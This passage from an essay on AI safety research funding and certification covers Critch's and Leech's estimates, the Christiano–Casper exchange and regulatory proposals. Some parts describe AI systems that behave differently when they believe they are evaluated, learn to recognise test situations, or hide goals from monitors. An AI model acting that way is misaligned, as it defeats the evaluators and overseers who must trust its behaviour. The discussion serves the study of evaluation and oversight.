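Critch was sceptical of alignment research too, which matters to anyone using his scores to argue for the second invented grant. He argued that it makes powerful systems easier to deploy and so leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He gave 8 out of 10 to interpretability, research on making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, partly because it could help institutions understand one another's systems. He expected companies to take up this work too, since they need to understand their own products, and forecast that its neglect score would fall from 6 to 2 by 2030. Hendrycks's guide already gave transparency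 research its lowest rating for neglect in 2022.

A calculation elsewhere in Critch's overview supports robustness research more strongly than its score does. If people carry out an AI operation a million times and want to be just 55% sure that it never causes a disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation. If the first 1,000 operations are safe, the zero-failure formula shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million. Even that assumes that conditions stay the same. Critch counts this as a reason to study robustness for its educational value, which the overview rates 4 out of 10.

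### How much does nearby research count?

Companies are not the only outsiders who might do the work. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, estimated how much academics contribute to controlling advanced AI without setting out to. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and calculated the relevant share of their work as

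(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share on the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps current safety. SL is the fraction of current safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

With invented values of 90% for C, 5% for S, and 10% for each overlap, the model gives a relevant share of 0.009 + 0.005, or 1.4%. Applied to 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 1,260 people. Leech assumed that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves 252. A review of the dedicated field's output in 2019 included about 110 researchers. On these numbers, outsiders contribute more than the people who work on the problem deliberately.

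Readers objected mainly to the discount. One reader, Buck, guessed that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If there are 110 of them, outsiders contribute the equivalent of 47 people, and the discount in this example would have to be 96%. Another reader, Vojta, was unsure whether not knowing about the long-term risk makes a researcher 10% or 98% less useful. The outsiders' contribution could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 25 to 1,134 people, so a headcount is hardly enough to estimate it.

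Ben Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that most problems benefit from research in neighbouring fields, so AI safety becomes a lower priority only if it benefits from it more than other problems do. Leech did not think the estimate changed the field's priority, and wrote in a later review that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

The most important objection for certification research is that some parts of safety cannot replace each other. Suppose a safe outcome requires systems that are robust and have acceptable goals. If the chance of achieving robustness is 90% and the chance of achieving acceptable goals is 10%, the chance of achieving both is 9%, assuming they are independent. Adding five percentage points to the chance of robustness raises this to 9.5%, while adding them to the chance of acceptable goals raises it to 13.5%. So as industry spends more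 on robustness, an outside funder can gain more by working on goals.

One commenter applied a similar argument to formal verification. A proof needs a specification, and nobody has written one for a property such as "doesn't manipulate us". Until someone does, better proof tools will not help much with proving it. The commenter allowed that such tools could become useful later, and they can already help secure the software that confines AI agents.

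### Are car reliability and alignment the same problem?

How much carries over also depends on whether an unreliable car and a misaligned AI have the same kind of fault. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a reply that he said was not an objection. He argued that engineers will have to develop better techniques for robustness, reliability and anomaly detection for self-driving cars to go well, and that researchers could later adapt these techniques to more dangerous systems.

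In the discussion that followed, Christiano said his group wanted anomaly detection to solve two problems. One is an AI that understands the world so differently from people that it answers questions by working out what a human would say, even when that is false. The other is an AI that knows someone is evaluating it and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act. Christiano thought the first was unlikely to be serious for cars, because engineers can check the answers against what was on the road. He also thought cars had much more pressing problems.

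Casper replied that any misaligned model has some set of inputs that makes it do bad things, so a tool that finds such inputs in one system ought to be useful in others. Casper treats these faults as one class with many causes. Christiano, however, is looking for particular causes, and doubts that they play much of a role in car crashes.

Another participant suggested a test case, a tool that detects whether a model is being truthful. The tool would not make a car safer, because a car that misses a pedestrian is not hiding anything. Casper answered that the underlying technique, which compares a network's internal activity for contrasting inputs, could have quite different uses. They came close to agreeing that improving the general technique helps both fields, while tailoring it to truthfulness helps mainly one.

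Casper is probably right that a good method for finding hidden misbehaviour would be useful to carmakers. But a funder can leave the problem to carmakers only if the methods they pay for would also find hidden misbehaviour, which is much less likely. If a driving system recognised the simulator and drove perfectly there, a falsification tool would find no crashes, however much the industry had spent on it. This was mostly a theoretical worry in 2022, but AI agents have since been shown to act differently depending on whether they believe their surroundings are real.

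### How a working technique makes a rule possible

Research can also change the demand for evidence. Critch thinks changing it is the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. Lawmakers usually require only what seems technically achievable. Companies can easily claim that a rule would be impossible to follow if the technique it requires is ten years of research away, but this is harder to claim if the technique is only one year away. Once one company uses the technique, the others have little excuse for not using it. Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how well their solutions work, because people will stop believing such claims.

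Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a case in which missing techniques delayed a rule. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the main risks from AI would take and how best to test for them. Anthropic feared that detailed legislation would create pointless work and miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws instead. Critch's argument predicts this, but a company would also find it convenient to believe that detailed rules for it would be misguided. It is therefore unclear whether better tests would have removed a real reason for delay or only an excuse.

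F3269, the aviation standard for runtime assurance, was written after a working system existed, which is the order Critch describes. But manufacturers wanted F3269 because it offered them a cheaper route to approval. A rule about hidden goals would add to AI developers' costs and might produce findings they don't want, so a working technique might not be enough to get the rule adopted.

EASA worked partly in the opposite order with neural networks, setting objectives before there was an agreed way to meet them. It could do this because no company can sell an airliner in Europe without its approval, which lets it create demand for a technique before the technique exists.

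### Who might pay for research on AI goals?

Ordinary customers already create some of the demand. Ben Garfinkel, whom Leech cites, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns only to minimise dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or tear open cushions to get at dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so its maker has to give it better goals. But customers can't see a goal that affects the robot's behaviour only when nobody is checking, so makers would probably pay for evidence about such goals only if a regulator required it.

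The European Union has begun to regulate general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which would justify spending a lot on evidence of safety. The code of practice that accompanies the Act includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

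Amodei wants the United States to regulate the most capable AI models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Under the proposal he published in June, a qualified third party would test each model for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the plan, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

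Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced development. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that complying with such a law should not protect a company from liability. That would help sustain demand, because fear of lawsuits is one reason carmakers follow ISO 26262 even though no law requires it.

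None of these proposals is law yet, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they have been poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI has published its own plan for federal rules, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block a model's release. Without that power, the evaluator would resemble METR more than the FAA.

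A state might act first. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version does not include this requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

The federal government may already be using a cruder power. The advocacy group ARI wrote this summer, in its plan for federal rules, that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. That would get developers' attention, but it doesn't give researchers a standard to work toward. A manufacturer can pay for research on a proof or a test when it knows the authority might accept the result. If the criteria are secret, lobbying may be a better use of its money.

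Even a clear rule on loss of control might not create much demand for research on models' goals at first. A developer can instead argue that its model is too weak to escape control or that a monitor would catch it, and both claims are easier to support than a claim about the model's goals. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about its July models mainly because their capabilities were limited. Once a model is too capable for that argument, its developer will need evidence about what the model would do if nobody could catch or stop it. Companies that wait until then to pay for the research could be several years too late, which is a strong reason for someone else to start it earlier.

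### Delay and narrowing

Certification has usually been slow to accept new methods. Nine years passed between Airbus's first use of proofs in place of tests and the supplement that formally allowed them. F3269 came 19 years after the Simplex paper, and the committee on AI in aircraft has worked for seven years on a standard that is still a draft. Amodei notes that AI models took only four years to go from hardly being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Legislators can act faster than standards committees, but they cannot create a reliable test by passing a law. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors' methods are already falling behind the systems they evaluate.

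Once a test counts towards approval, research also tends to narrow to what the test measures. Research on explaining AI decisions is a cautionary example. A commenter on Leech's post, who was introducing AI into hospital radiology clinics, described intense pressure on companies to make their models explainable, partly from European privacy law. Researchers responded with many methods, but the commenter thought more than 90% of this work had very little value for understanding how the models operate, because its main purpose was to increase users' trust. Hendrycks and a co-author similarly dismissed nearly all work on saliency maps, a common type of heatmap used to explain a model's decisions. These maps satisfy a customer who wants an explanation but would be little use for finding a hidden goal.

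Robustness research has narrowed in a similar way. Hendrycks's guide lists the criticism that most of this research studies particular small changes to images and ignores larger or unforeseen ones. Small changes are easy to turn into a benchmark, and the 2026 verification competition still used many problems based on them.

A test for hidden goals could work less well. Suppose a regulator adopted a fixed set of 500 situations in which a model is tempted to deceive its users. Developers would train their models until they passed. Some models might become honest and others might learn to recognise the 500 situations, but both would get the same score. Companies would have a good commercial reason to study how to pass, and much less reason to find out which kind of model they had. Christiano raised a related concern about his own work on anomaly detection. He wrote that if reviewers judged it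 by whether it prevented car crashes, satisfying them would push the research in an unhealthy direction.

Regulators could reduce the problem by paying evaluators to find failures that are not on any list. Anthropic's framework calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have enough funding and model access. An evaluator with a steady income and no fixed test to administer could become a customer for new methods of detecting hidden goals, but someone would still have to develop the first of these methods before that customer existed.
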